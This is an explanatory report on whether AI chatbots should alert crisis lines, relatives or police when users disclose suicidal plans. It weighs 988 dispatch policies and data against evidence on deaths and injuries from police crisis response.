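# Should AI systems ever trigger emergency intervention, given the harms of police crisis response?

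## Who responds to a mental-health crisis and how an AI system can summon them

Many people use general-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to talk about distress, and some use them to talk about killing themselves. If a user writes that they have decided how to die and have what they need within reach, the chatbot can reply, and the company that runs it may also be able to alert a relative, a crisis counselor, an ambulance, or the police. The user may die if nobody intervenes, but intervention can also lead to a death because the people who arrive may be armed police. Even a visit that ends without violence may lead to a forced hospital stay and leave the person unwilling to ever ask for help again.

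### The people who could respond

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people talk with someone in distress. The US national line is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. It is a network of more than 200 independent centers, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A 988 counselor can listen, ask about safety, calm the situation and point the person to local services, but cannot come in person.

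A mobile crisis team can travel to the person in place of police. It consists of mental-health workers, sometimes with a medic or a peer supporter (someone who has lived through a crisis of their own). According to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the 988 line, these teams typically ask directly about suicide, resolve the crisis where the person is, write a safety plan with them and arrange follow-up care. Hours vary from place to place, so there may be no team to send overnight. Only 34 states reported statewide teams as of 2024, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organization KFF.

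Some places have co-responder teams instead or as well. On these teams, a police officer and a mental-health worker answer calls together. SAMHSA also uses the term for teams that pair a mental-health worker with emergency medical staff.

Americans reach the emergency services (police, ambulance and fire) through 911. An ambulance crew can treat an overdose or a wound and take the person to a hospital. Police can force a door, take away a weapon and, under state law, bring in an unwilling person for an involuntary hold, which is detention in a hospital for psychiatric assessment without consent. Police also carry out most welfare checks, which are visits to see whether a person is safe.

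Family and friends can also respond. They have almost no legal powers and usually no training, but they may be in the next room, and they can sit with the person and move whatever the person meant to use for self-harm out of reach. Some users, however, are in danger partly because of a relative.

### How 988 differs from 911

Most calls to 988 are handled entirely through conversation, whereas a 911 dispatcher's job is to send someone. SAMHSA reports that only a small percentage of 988 callers need the 911 system, and many of them agree to its involvement. SAMHSA's later guide for local officials, *988 & 911* (2025), states that 911 was not designed for behavioral health emergencies, although its police, medics and firefighters had to handle them for decades.

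Voluntary dispatch means sending emergency services with the agreement of the person at risk. Involuntary dispatch, which crisis lines often call "active rescue" or "involuntary emergency rescue", means sending them without that agreement. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) also counts dispatch as involuntary when the person is medically unable to agree, for example because they have passed out.

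988 and 911 also differ in how precisely they can locate a caller. To locate someone, a 988 counselor has only a phone number, or an IP address if the person is using web chat. The network sends calls to a center near the caller's approximate location, but GAO found that, as of March 2026, it still sorted texts by area code and chats by the zip code that the person typed in. If a counselor fears for someone's life, 911 can ask the phone carrier or internet provider for an exact location. Like the counselor, a chatbot company may not know where a user in danger is unless the user has given an address.

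The user at two in the morning may need 911 rather than 988, depending on when they intend to act. SAMHSA's examples of when to call 911 include a suicide attempt in progress and a person with a specific plan and the means who is carrying it out or intends to do so immediately. This user has mentioned a plan and the means but not the timing. Crisis workers would ask about timing to judge whether there is imminent risk, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Under the 988 Lifeline guide, counselors can reach that judgment when a person states both a desire and an intent to die and is capable of carrying it through. If the user says they intend to act tonight, the response could change from talking with them to sending an ambulance.

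The person's willingness to accept help matters almost as much. SAMHSA suggests that call centers sort cases into four levels, each with its own responder:

| Level | Situation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No immediate danger to anyone | Referral to a local professional or service |
| Mild | In crisis, but able and willing to accept help remotely; no immediate threat to others | Help by phone, text or chat |
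| Moderate | The situation could get worse | A mobile crisis team, or police with crisis training |
| Higher | Imminent danger to the person or to others | Ambulance, police or both, with mental-health staff where possible |

Someone with a plan who is still talking and agrees to continue might belong in the second row, but belongs in the last if they have announced a time and stopped replying. The scheme relies on a trained operator to ask the questions and revise the classification during the call, and a program that only scans messages for danger does neither.

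Other countries also have separate emergency numbers and crisis lines. In Britain, the emergency number is 999 and the best-known crisis line is Samaritans, a charity. The emergency number across the European Union is 112, and crisis lines differ by country.

### What an AI system can do

Escalation means any step by which an AI system or its operator, the company that runs it, involves someone outside the conversation. From least to most intrusive, the options are:

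1. Keep talking. The system responds with sympathy, asks about danger and declines to give information about methods. Nobody else learns anything, so this is not yet escalation.
2. Show a helpline. In August 2025 ChatGPT pointed Americans to 988, British users to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). This is not escalation either, since the user may ignore the number.
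3. Offer a warm transfer. The system connects the person directly to a human helper and stays until that helper has taken over. The user has to agree, but does not have to dial or begin the story again with a stranger.
4. Alert a trusted contact or a parent. A trusted contact is a person whom the user has named in advance to be told if the user seems to be in danger. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may have had less say.
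5. Send the case to company reviewers. People whom the user has never met read some of the conversation and judge how serious it is.
6. Refer the case to police or ambulance. A police referral is a company passing information about a user to police on its own initiative. Strangers may then arrive at the user's home, whether or not the user wants them.

The list ranks the steps by intrusion, which isn't always the order they happen in. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes how ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature first warns the user, then has trained staff review the case, and only then sends the contact a short message with no transcript. The review, step five, therefore comes before the message, step four. The ranking of these two steps is also debatable. A reviewer reads far more than the contact does, but the contact knows the user personally, and many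 people would rather confide in a stranger than have their mother find out.

Each step needs its own escalation threshold, which is the amount of evidence of danger required before anyone may take it. The threshold for showing a phone number can be low, since showing it to someone who does not need it does very little harm. Sending police needs a much higher threshold because sending them to the wrong home can do great harm.

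Simple steps such as recommending a helpline can still fail, as the case of Sophie Rottenberg shows. She was a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her parents learned that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the exchanges from a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Neither her human therapist nor her best friend knew she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, which chatbots do not provide. One death cannot show that an alert would have worked, but this case shows that a person may disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot, and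 that displaying a helpline number may not lead to further help.

### Three meanings of "trigger"

An AI system "triggering" emergency intervention can mean any of three arrangements, which differ in who makes the decision.

The mildest intervention is to help the user contact someone. The chatbot can find the right number, offer a button that dials it, or draft a text to a friend. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned to add one-click access to emergency services. Because any dispatch starts with the user's own request, this approach avoids most concerns about privacy and false alarms, but it doesn't help users who won't reach out.

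In a staff decision, software flags a conversation and a person at the company decides what to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violence. Automated tools flag accounts, trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, and a small share of cases are investigated further. The company notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI has treated suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, and the 2026 account mentions police only in connection with danger to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure comes from an announcement about violence and doesn't show how often the company calls anyone about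 a suicidal user.

Human review catches some false alarms, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, according to Engadget, which is slow for someone who has the means of suicide within reach. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of alerts to teenagers' families that were never sent.

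The last possibility is an autonomous call, in which the model phones or messages someone without a human deciding first. The call would take seconds at any hour, but it would pass on every mistake the model made. A 911 dispatcher would still choose whom to send, but would base that choice on the model's report. OpenAI's published procedures for alerting parents, trusted contacts and police all include human review first.

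Evidence for one of these arrangements does not carry over to the others. If people do well after a button helps them reach 988, that is a reason to build the button, but it is of very little help in deciding whether a model should be able to call the police.

### How many people disclose suicidal intent

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. In August 2026 NPR applied the same 2025 rate to a user base that had grown to 900 million and got more than 1.35 million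 people a week.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when counting something so rare. The rarity also makes alerts unreliable. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test caught every case and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, then among a million people it would flag all 100 who are sick and about 10,000 who are not. Only about 1% of its alerts would be correct, a share known as the test's positive predictive value.

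A user who states a plan is in far more danger than the average user, but most people who make plans do not die. An estimated 5.7 million American adults and adolescents planned or attempted suicide in 2024, according to GAO, and just over 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. That is more than a hundred people for every death. Some of them surely lived because somebody stepped in, and many needed help. But if a company sent an ambulance or a patrol car for every stated plan, most would go to people who were going to survive the year.

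Sending everyone to a crisis line would be gentler but could strain the lines. KFF reports that 988 has lately received close to 700,000 calls, texts and chats a month, or around 160,000 a week. In a 2025 survey, about three in four call centers reported staff shortages. The 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week are spread across the world, so only some of them could turn to 988. If a tenth of the 1.35 million did, its load would rise by more than four fifths.

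## How crisis lines decide to send help without consent

Counselors at 988 already make the decision an AI company would have to make. When someone they have never met and can't see describes wanting to die, they must decide whether to send emergency responders to that person's home. The network has detailed rules for this decision and some records of how often counselors send responders, but very little information about what happens to the person afterward.

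### What a 988 counselor has to do

Each independent center in the network must keep a written policy consistent with the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counselors must ask everyone, whatever their reason for contacting the line, whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. According to the 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, counselors should ask these questions within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. Asking early matters because someone who has already swallowed pills may not have time for a long talk first.

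If the person has been thinking about suicide, the counselor explores four topics. Desire covers the wish to die and feelings that contribute to it, such as hopelessness or feeling trapped. Intent covers whether the person means to act, including any plan or preparations. Capability covers anything that would make an attempt easier, such as past attempts, drunkenness or having the means at hand. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as supportive friends or reasons for living.

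Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, explain how these topics combine. Suicidal desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk by itself. Desire with both intent and capability does signal imminent risk, and buffers may not change that. If the caller has desire and only one of the other two, buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent. The model informs counselors' judgment but does not produce a score. Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how much each part contributes to imminent risk. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, still found no research on whether these factors predict short-term risk, and some psychiatrists doubt that anyone can predict it.

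The risk rating also depends on timing, which the user at two in the morning didn't mention. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, someone who has a plan but doesn't intend to act immediately is at moderate risk. The risk is high if the person is likely to act soon or has already begun.

The network defines an attempt in progress as any action the person has already taken in order to die, or any action that could be lethal, whatever its purpose. An overdose is usually a clear case. Someone sitting on a ledge or holding a gun is harder to classify, because they have taken a step toward suicide but a counselor may still be able to talk them out of it. Counselors must try to do that before asking for emergency services.

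Once a counselor finds imminent risk or an attempt in progress, they must seek the person's cooperation and use the least invasive step that would keep the person safe. The person might agree to a safety plan, give the means of suicide to a friend, accept a visit from a mobile crisis team or get a ride to a hospital. Involuntary dispatch is a last resort, but the counselor must request emergency services, with or without consent, if the person still cannot or will not do anything to stay safe or if an attempt is already under way. For example, if a caller has taken an overdose, the counselor must call emergency services even if the caller refuses all help.

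A supervisor has to be reachable at all hours. Ideally the counselor gets a supervisor's approval before requesting a dispatch, but each crisis center decides when approval is required. The center then has to confirm that responders reached the person, for instance by staying on the line until they arrive or by checking with the local 911 center. Afterward, ideally within 72 hours, a supervisor reviews whether the counselor sought consent, tried every other option and asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document stating what treatment a person would want in a crisis.

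Some critics think these rules have changed little in practice. The current policy replaced an older one in December 2022 and dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that "in a functional way, it is not that different".

### Why 988 overrides a refusal

The 988 Lifeline explains its reasons for intervening without consent in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024). It cites research that suicidal people usually remain ambivalent about dying until the danger passes or they die, and treats a call to a suicide prevention service as a sign of that ambivalence. It also argues that suicidal distress narrows a person's thinking so they cannot consider other ways to ease their pain, and that psychosis, drugs or alcohol can further impair their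 judgment. If this is right, a person's refusal of help during a crisis is a poor guide to what they would want a week later.

The network agrees with its opponents that the value of a police response for preventing suicide is questionable, that police are armed, and that some of these encounters end in injury or death. It acknowledges that Black and Indigenous people, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities face greater danger, and that an involuntary intervention can leave people too ashamed or traumatized to seek help again. Ambulance and hospital bills can also worsen the money troubles that helped make someone suicidal. The network still concludes that counselors should intervene when the person would otherwise probably die.

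The argument from ambivalence is weaker for chatbots. Someone who calls 988 has chosen a service that exists to prevent suicide, while someone who confides in ChatGPT may have chosen it because they expected it not to tell anyone. Opening a chatbot for homework or company is not evidence of a wish to be rescued. The points about distress and intoxication apply equally to chatbot users, but a company would have to judge a user's state from text alone.

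### How "under 2%" and "one in four" can both be true

Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network for the federal government, has long reported that fewer than 2% of calls lead to contact with emergency services. Drapeau, its director of research, wrote his paper partly to explain that figure to a public that fears police involvement. His largest dataset comes from centers that reported their imminent-risk calls between October 2019 and September 2023. Counselors there answered 1,968,317 calls and classed 66,209 of them, or 3.4%, as imminent risk.

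| Outcome | Calls | Share of all answered calls | Compared with imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help sent with the person's agreement | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Help sent without agreement | 16,402 | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Help sent, person not found | 5,578 | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| Total | 38,759 | 2.0% | 58.5% |

Both percentages describe the same dispatches. Most people who call 988 are not about to kill themselves, so counselors send help on about one call in fifty. When counselors judge the risk to be imminent, they send help more than half the time, with about one involuntary dispatch for every four such calls. The low figure would therefore mislead someone who is about to tell a counselor that they intend to die tonight, though it is fair reassurance for someone who calls because they are lonely.

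A separate group of centers, which take calls when local ones can't, had similar results. They sent help on 1.7% of 1,155,584 calls, and their involuntary dispatches equaled 19.2% of their imminent-risk calls. If counselors sent help without consent on even 0.8% of the 15.8 million calls to 988 that KFF counts since July 2022, that would be more than 100,000 dispatches, though the true number would be somewhat lower because some callers hang up before anyone answers.

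Drapeau has serious doubts about these data. Centers reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls as separate totals, so nobody can tell how many dispatches came from imminent-risk calls. "One in four" is one total divided by the other, and the true share could be different. It is also unclear how counselors recorded calls in which the danger was imminent at the start but had passed by the end. In the last three months of 2019, centers reported 7,238 imminent-risk calls and 16,291 calls that needed no dispatch because the risk had fallen. If all 16,291 began as imminent-risk calls and the two groups did not overlap, the involuntary share for that quarter would drop from about 20% to 6%.

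The total could also be inaccurate. The reporting form's instructions suggest that centers may have counted a call twice when responders could not find the person, once as a dispatch and once as a person not found. Removing all possible duplicates would lower the overall rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. Some centers skipped months or sent conflicting entries for the same month. Participation was voluntary, and the number of centers reporting in this group fell from 92 to 20 over the four years, so the later figures may not represent the network.

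The averages also hide large differences between centers. In 2007, four centers gave the network data on 42,242 calls, and counselors sent emergency services on 2.4% of them. One center did so on 44 of 9,707 calls (0.5%) and another on 280 of 3,283 (8.5%). The network took the gap as a sign that centers were defining imminent risk differently, responding to it differently, or both, though some centers may have had more callers in acute danger.

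These figures don't show how often police came, because the reporting form's "emergency rescue" category grouped police and sheriffs with ambulances, fire departments, hospital emergency departments and mobile crisis teams. The police share of 988 dispatches is therefore unknown, so these data can't show how many callers face the dangers of a police response.

### What counselors do when an attempt is under way

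The rules on imminent risk came about because counselors used to do too little. For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007), researchers listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 centers in an earlier national network. A suicide attempt was in progress during 33 of the calls. Counselors are known to have sent emergency services in 6 of those cases. In another 8, the caller changed their mind, and in the remaining 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger.

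Counselors often did not ask whether a suicide attempt was in progress. Joiner (2007) describes 159 cases in which a counselor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had settled on a method. The counselor asked in only 30 of them. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at eight centers. Counselors sent emergency services for 37.9% of those who had done something to kill themselves just before calling.

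The network responded with its first imminent-risk policy. To see whether counselors were following it, Gould and colleagues asked 132 of them at eight centers to fill in a form after every call they judged to involve imminent risk, over several months of 2012. Of the 491 forms collected, 99 described an attempt in progress. Counselors sent emergency services on 76 of these calls, 47 without the caller's cooperation and 30 with it (one call was counted in both groups). On 10 others, they reduced the danger enough that emergency services weren't needed. They took a less invasive step on 11 more and recorded no intervention on the remaining 2.

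The share of these emergencies that led to a dispatch roughly doubled, from 38% to 77%, which was the policy's aim. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the counselors in 2012 reported on their own calls, which researchers could not check against an independent record, and the earlier study grouped its callers slightly differently. The counselors also knew the policy that the researchers were checking.

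Across 491 calls, counselors sent emergency services without consent on 24.6% and with it on 19.1%. On 192 calls (39.1%), they judged by the end that the risk had fallen enough that no one needed to be sent. If they had called 911 as soon as the risk seemed imminent, they would have sent responders to those people too. An AI system that raised an alert at the first worrying message would also cause unnecessary dispatches unless someone talked with the user before deciding whether to send help.

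Callers who engaged with the counselor were much less likely to face an involuntary intervention, which happened on 18% of calls with high engagement and 54% of calls with low engagement. This does not prove that a better conversation would have avoided the dispatch, because people in the worst danger may be the least able to talk. But a company reviewer reading a transcript would have no chance to engage the user at all, and so couldn't build rapport or ask the question that the user left unanswered.

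The counselor's experience may also matter. Volunteers intervened without consent on 43% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Volunteers averaged fewer than seven hours a week on the phones, while paid staff averaged more than 28. The researchers could not separate the effect of being a volunteer from the effect of having less practice. They also could not check whether the volunteers were overreacting or the paid staff had grown too comfortable with risk.

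### When someone else raises the alarm

If an AI company contacted 988 about a user, the crisis line would consider it a third party. Third parties are usually worried relatives or friends. When one calls, counselors must try to reach the person at risk directly, perhaps through a three-way call. They may also ask the caller to stay with the person, remove any means of suicide, or drive them to a hospital. A company could help set up a conversation with the user, but it could not do any of these other things.

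Third-party calls are more likely to bring help that the person has not agreed to, which is unsurprising because someone who isn't on the line can't easily consent. Between April and September 2021, 163 centers reported involuntary dispatches equal to 28.3% of their third-party imminent-risk calls and voluntary dispatches equal to 16.0%. When people at risk called for themselves, involuntary dispatches equaled 25.8% of calls and voluntary ones 26.4%. In *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues found that 58.1% of 172 third-party calls about people at imminent risk involved contact with emergency services. A company therefore could not assume that reporting a user to 988 would keep the police away.

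### Lines with other rules

Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support phone line for trans people, does not send emergency services without the caller's consent. Its report *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on the experiences of people who have sought help from crisis lines and calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. It argues that 988 fails to provide safe, consensual and effective care and has made non-consensual intervention systematic. Callers who know that nobody will be sent without their consent have less reason to hide how bad things are, and talking frankly may keep them alive. But the rule also means that a caller who has taken an overdose and refuses an ambulance may die while on the phone with a volunteer.

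Samaritans, the British charity, has traditionally taken a middle position. Its volunteers offer to call for help but generally respect an adult's decision to refuse it, with exceptions that include callers who seem unable to make a rational decision. Samaritans and 988 agree that impaired judgment can justify acting without consent, but 988 regards suicidal distress as a likely cause of impairment, while Samaritans presumes that a distressed adult can still decide.

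Crisis Text Line, a US text-based service, takes an approach closer to 988's. Its counselors first try to agree on a safety plan with the texter. If a texter in imminent danger won't or can't make one, Crisis Text Line can send emergency services. Lifeline Australia's practices are also consistent with 988's, according to the US network.

Users of all these kinds of service tend to speak well of them. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, cite surveys in which nearly 90% of Crisis Text Line respondents found the conversation helpful, and people who had contacted Samaritans reported feeling less alone and less afraid. In their own study of the US network, nearly 98% of suicidal callers said the call had helped.

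These results cannot show which dispatch rule is best. Some come from automated surveys and others from paid interviews, the services have different callers, and most callers would not be considered for involuntary dispatch under any rule. A useful comparison would follow similar people in similar danger under different rules and count how many died, attempted suicide or asked for help again. None of the evaluations described here compares Trans Lifeline, Samaritans, Crisis Text Line and 988 in this way.

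### What happens after the responders leave

Good results for crisis lines in general do not settle the matter. In the same 2025 study, Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called one of 12 crisis centers in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. Yet 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call, as had 51.6% of those who had been extremely likely to act. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have lived without calling.

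The study provides no evidence about people who were sent an ambulance or police, because counselors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part. Only two of those interviewed had a suicide attempt in progress when they called.

The 2012 forms cover such dispatches but record nothing after the call. Gould and colleagues saw no ethical or practical way to ask people at imminent risk for consent to a later interview. The older evaluation of 1,085 suicidal callers followed up within three weeks, but only 35% took part. A more recent review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, covers nine studies of phone crisis lines in several countries. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call, although they measured it in very different ways. These findings are evidence for talking to a counselor, but they provide little evidence about dispatching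 help.

Following high-risk callers is difficult but possible. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* describes an attempt to track 2,000 young callers to a Chinese hotline for a year. Researchers reached 1,656 of them at least once and found that 278 (16.8%) had gone on to a suicidal act. The callers they lost were more likely to have reported high intent at the start, so the true rate may be higher. The study did not examine dispatch, but a similar one at US centers that send help at very different rates could begin to show whether callers do better where counselors dispatch more often, if researchers accounted for how much danger the callers were in to begin with.

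## What police response and forced hospitalization do to people

Researchers know much more about some harms of sending help than about others. Journalists and nonprofits have counted the deaths, some cities keep records of police use of force, and economists have estimated how a forced hospital stay affects patients in one Pennsylvania county. These experiences plausibly lead people to hide suicidal thoughts, but the evidence comes mostly from opinion polls.

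### How many people in crisis police kill

From 2015 through 2024, *The Washington Post* tried to record every fatal shooting by on-duty police in the US. It found at least 10,429, according to Truthout's *US Police Killed Someone Every 6.5 Hours on Average in 2024*. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* counts 2,053 people in that database who showed signs of mental illness, or about one in five. Government records are much less complete. For 2022, federal data compiled in University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Civilian Deaths in Police Shootings and Interventions* show 806 deaths from any kind of contact with police, while the Post found 1,097 from shootings alone.

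The Post's category is broad. In the database's first year, it covered people who had expressed suicidal intentions and people with a history of mental illness that police or relatives confirmed (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015). For some of them, the illness had little to do with why the police came. If officers shot a man during a robbery and his sister later told a reporter that he had bipolar disorder, he could be counted among the 2,053.

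An AI company deciding whether to call for help needs the narrower count of people who died after police came because of a crisis. Sam Fischer, of the Harvard Injury Control Research Center, says these deaths make up 12% of fatal police shootings. He gave the figure in CBS News' *Harvard researchers investigate link between mental health crises and police shootings* (2026), when he was close to publishing his data, and the story does not give the years it covers. If the share held for the whole decade, about 125 people a year died this way.

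*Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) implies a somewhat lower number. The researchers reviewed news reports and other public records on 10,615 people whom police shot, fatally or not, between 2015 and 2020. Mental illness or substance use played a part in 2,454 of these cases (23%). Of all the shootings, 631 followed a report of a suicidal or behavioral health emergency and 156 followed a welfare check, or about 131 a year in total. Two-thirds of the 2,454 people died. If the same proportion of the 131 died, there were about 90 deaths a year after police came to help with a crisis or check on someone. The true number could be higher, because the researchers recorded only one initial event for each shooting and may have classed some crises as domestic disputes.

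According to the records, 81% of the 2,454 people were violent or threatening toward others. About half had a gun, a quarter had a knife and 8% were unarmed. In 245 cases, or about 41 a year, the person showed only suicidal or self-harming behavior. These descriptions come largely from news stories that rely on police accounts, so they may exaggerate the threat. Half of the shootings took place in a private home. A clinician or other non-police responder was present at 21 of them.

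The Post stopped counting at the end of 2024, but Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) continues a similar count that also includes deaths from Tasers, vehicles and other causes. Police killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, and 260 of them had shown symptoms of mental or behavioral health problems. In 231 of those cases (89%), the encounter began with a member of the public asking for police, though the count does not break down the reasons for most of these requests. An AI company that reported a user would be making the same kind of request.

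### Where "16 times more likely" comes from

Campaigners often say that people with mental illness are 16 times more likely than others to be killed by police. The number comes from the Treatment Advocacy Center, a US nonprofit that wants more hospital beds and wider use of court-ordered treatment. Fuller, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Overlooked in the Undercounted*, published it there and explained how they calculated it:

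1. Police stopped or approached about 36.2 million people in 2011, and an estimated 999 people died in encounters with police.
2. About 25% of the dead, or 250 people, had a severe mental illness.
3. About 2% of American adults have a severe mental illness and receive no treatment. The calculation assumes that they also made up 2% of the people police stopped, or 724,000.
4. That gives 34.5 deaths per 100,000 stops for people with untreated severe mental illness, compared with 2.1 per 100,000 for everyone else, a ratio of about 16.

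The number of stops cancels out, leaving (25% ÷ 2%) ÷ (75% ÷ 98%), so the ratio depends only on the 25% and 2% figures, and both are doubtful. The 25% comes from media counts of people with any reported sign of mental illness, many of whom may have been receiving treatment or had a milder condition.

The 2% is a worse problem, because people with severe mental illness meet police much more often than other people do. According to the same report, they account for at least one in ten calls for police service. Replacing 2% with 10% gives (25% ÷ 10%) ÷ (75% ÷ 90%), or 3. This isn't a proper estimate either, because the one-in-ten figure includes people in treatment and counts calls rather than stops. But it shows that the claimed risk "during a police incident" could be several times too high.

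A large ratio is more believable when it compares residents' chances of being killed by police in a given year, including residents who never meet police. Someone who meets police five times as often can face five times the yearly risk even if each meeting is no more dangerous than anyone else's. *Specialized Mental Health Crisis Response Activities Within US Law Enforcement Agencies* cites a lower ratio of just over seven for people who show signs of mental illness. Human Rights Watch repeats the figure of 16 but applies it to everyone with a serious mental health condition, not only those who are untreated.

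### The risk of one police visit

These ratios don't measure how likely a visit is to end in a death. Emergency centers handled at least 24 million mental health crisis calls in 2023, according to Police1's *Most mental health crisis calls still answered by 911, not 988*, which takes the number from an organization that develops scripts for dispatchers. At 205 deaths a year, that is about one death for every 117,000 calls.

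Dividing the 205 deaths by the 24 million calls does not give the risk of dying in a police visit after a crisis call. Many of the 205 people died in encounters that had nothing to do with a crisis call, which makes the risk look too high, but many of the calls never led to a police visit, which makes it look too low. A dispatcher may have calmed the caller, transferred them to 988 or sent only an ambulance, and several neighbors may have called about the same person.

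The count of deaths is easier to correct than the count of visits. The work of Fischer and of Ward and colleagues suggests that between 90 and 125 people a year die after police come because of a crisis. There seems to be no national count of visits, only local counts that measure different things. MindSite News' *New York City's Effort to Send Mental Health Workers to Crises* reports that police still responded to 86% of 911 mental health calls in the precincts where the city can send health workers to some of them. *A Closer Look at Behavioral Health Crises and Police Responses*, from the California research institute PPIC, uses the state's records of police stops. The eight largest departments made about 2 million stops in 2023, and some 41,000 of them involved a person with a mental health condition or a psychiatric hold. This counts real encounters but leaves out visits in which officers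 talked to someone and left.

The table shows how the risk changes with the share of the 24 million calls that lead to a police visit. The 86% share comes from New York, and the other two are guesses.

| Share of calls that lead to a police visit | Visits a year | Risk of death per visit, at 90 deaths a year | Risk of death per visit, at 125 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
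| 50% | 12 million | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 86% | 20.6 million | 1 in 229,000 | 1 in 165,000 |

The crude figure of 1 in 117,000 falls in the middle of this range mostly by luck, because one of its two errors raises it and the other lowers it. If many callers were reporting the same incident, there were fewer visits than the table shows, and each was more dangerous.

An average also combines very different situations. Officers have little reason to fear for their own lives when they find someone sitting on a bed with a bottle of pills, but they may shoot within seconds if the person is holding a gun. The user at two in the morning said they had the means within reach but didn't say what it was. If it is a gun, both the suicide risk and the danger of sending police are higher than usual.

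Police elsewhere kill far fewer people, although those they kill are just as likely to have been mentally ill. Fuller and colleagues cite an Australian count of 41 people whom police shot dead from 1990 to 1997, at least a third of whom had a diagnosed mental illness or depression. In England and Wales, just under half of the people involved in police fatalities had a mental health condition. The Australian count averages about five deaths a year, while American police fatally shoot about a thousand people a year. Adjusted for population, the American rate is more than ten times as high.

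Australia's risk is lower even though police there still handle mental health calls. The law requires them to respond at any hour, and they mostly do so without a health worker, according to *Who you gonna call?*. Guns probably explain part of the difference. David Hemenway, who directs the Harvard center, told CBS News that US states with more guns have more killings both of police and by police. A company with users in many countries therefore can't assume that they all face the American level of risk.

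### Injuries and other force

Most people survive when police use force on them, and few of these cases make the news. MindSite News and its student partners asked the 100 largest US cities for records of 911 mental health calls and police use of force. Records from 16 cities were good enough to match a call to what officers then did. The reporters found almost 5,000 cases in which police used non-fatal force on someone in crisis, or 78 for every death.

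From 2016 to 2022, police in San Diego killed eight people in crisis and used nonfatal force on more than 1,500. In Portland, Oregon, they killed five and used nonfatal force on more than 700. Nonfatal force can mean anything from handcuffing someone or drawing a Taser, which only some departments record as force, to shooting a person who survives. In Miami, police shot Donald Armstrong at least six times on his mother's porch after she called them for help. He was holding a screwdriver. He survived but is now paralyzed from the waist down.

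If the ratio of 78 to 1 held nationwide, 205 deaths a year would imply about 16,000 uses of non-fatal force, or one for every 1,500 crisis calls. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 16 cities and relies on loose definitions. It suggests that a visit is perhaps a hundred times more likely to end in non-fatal force than in a killing.

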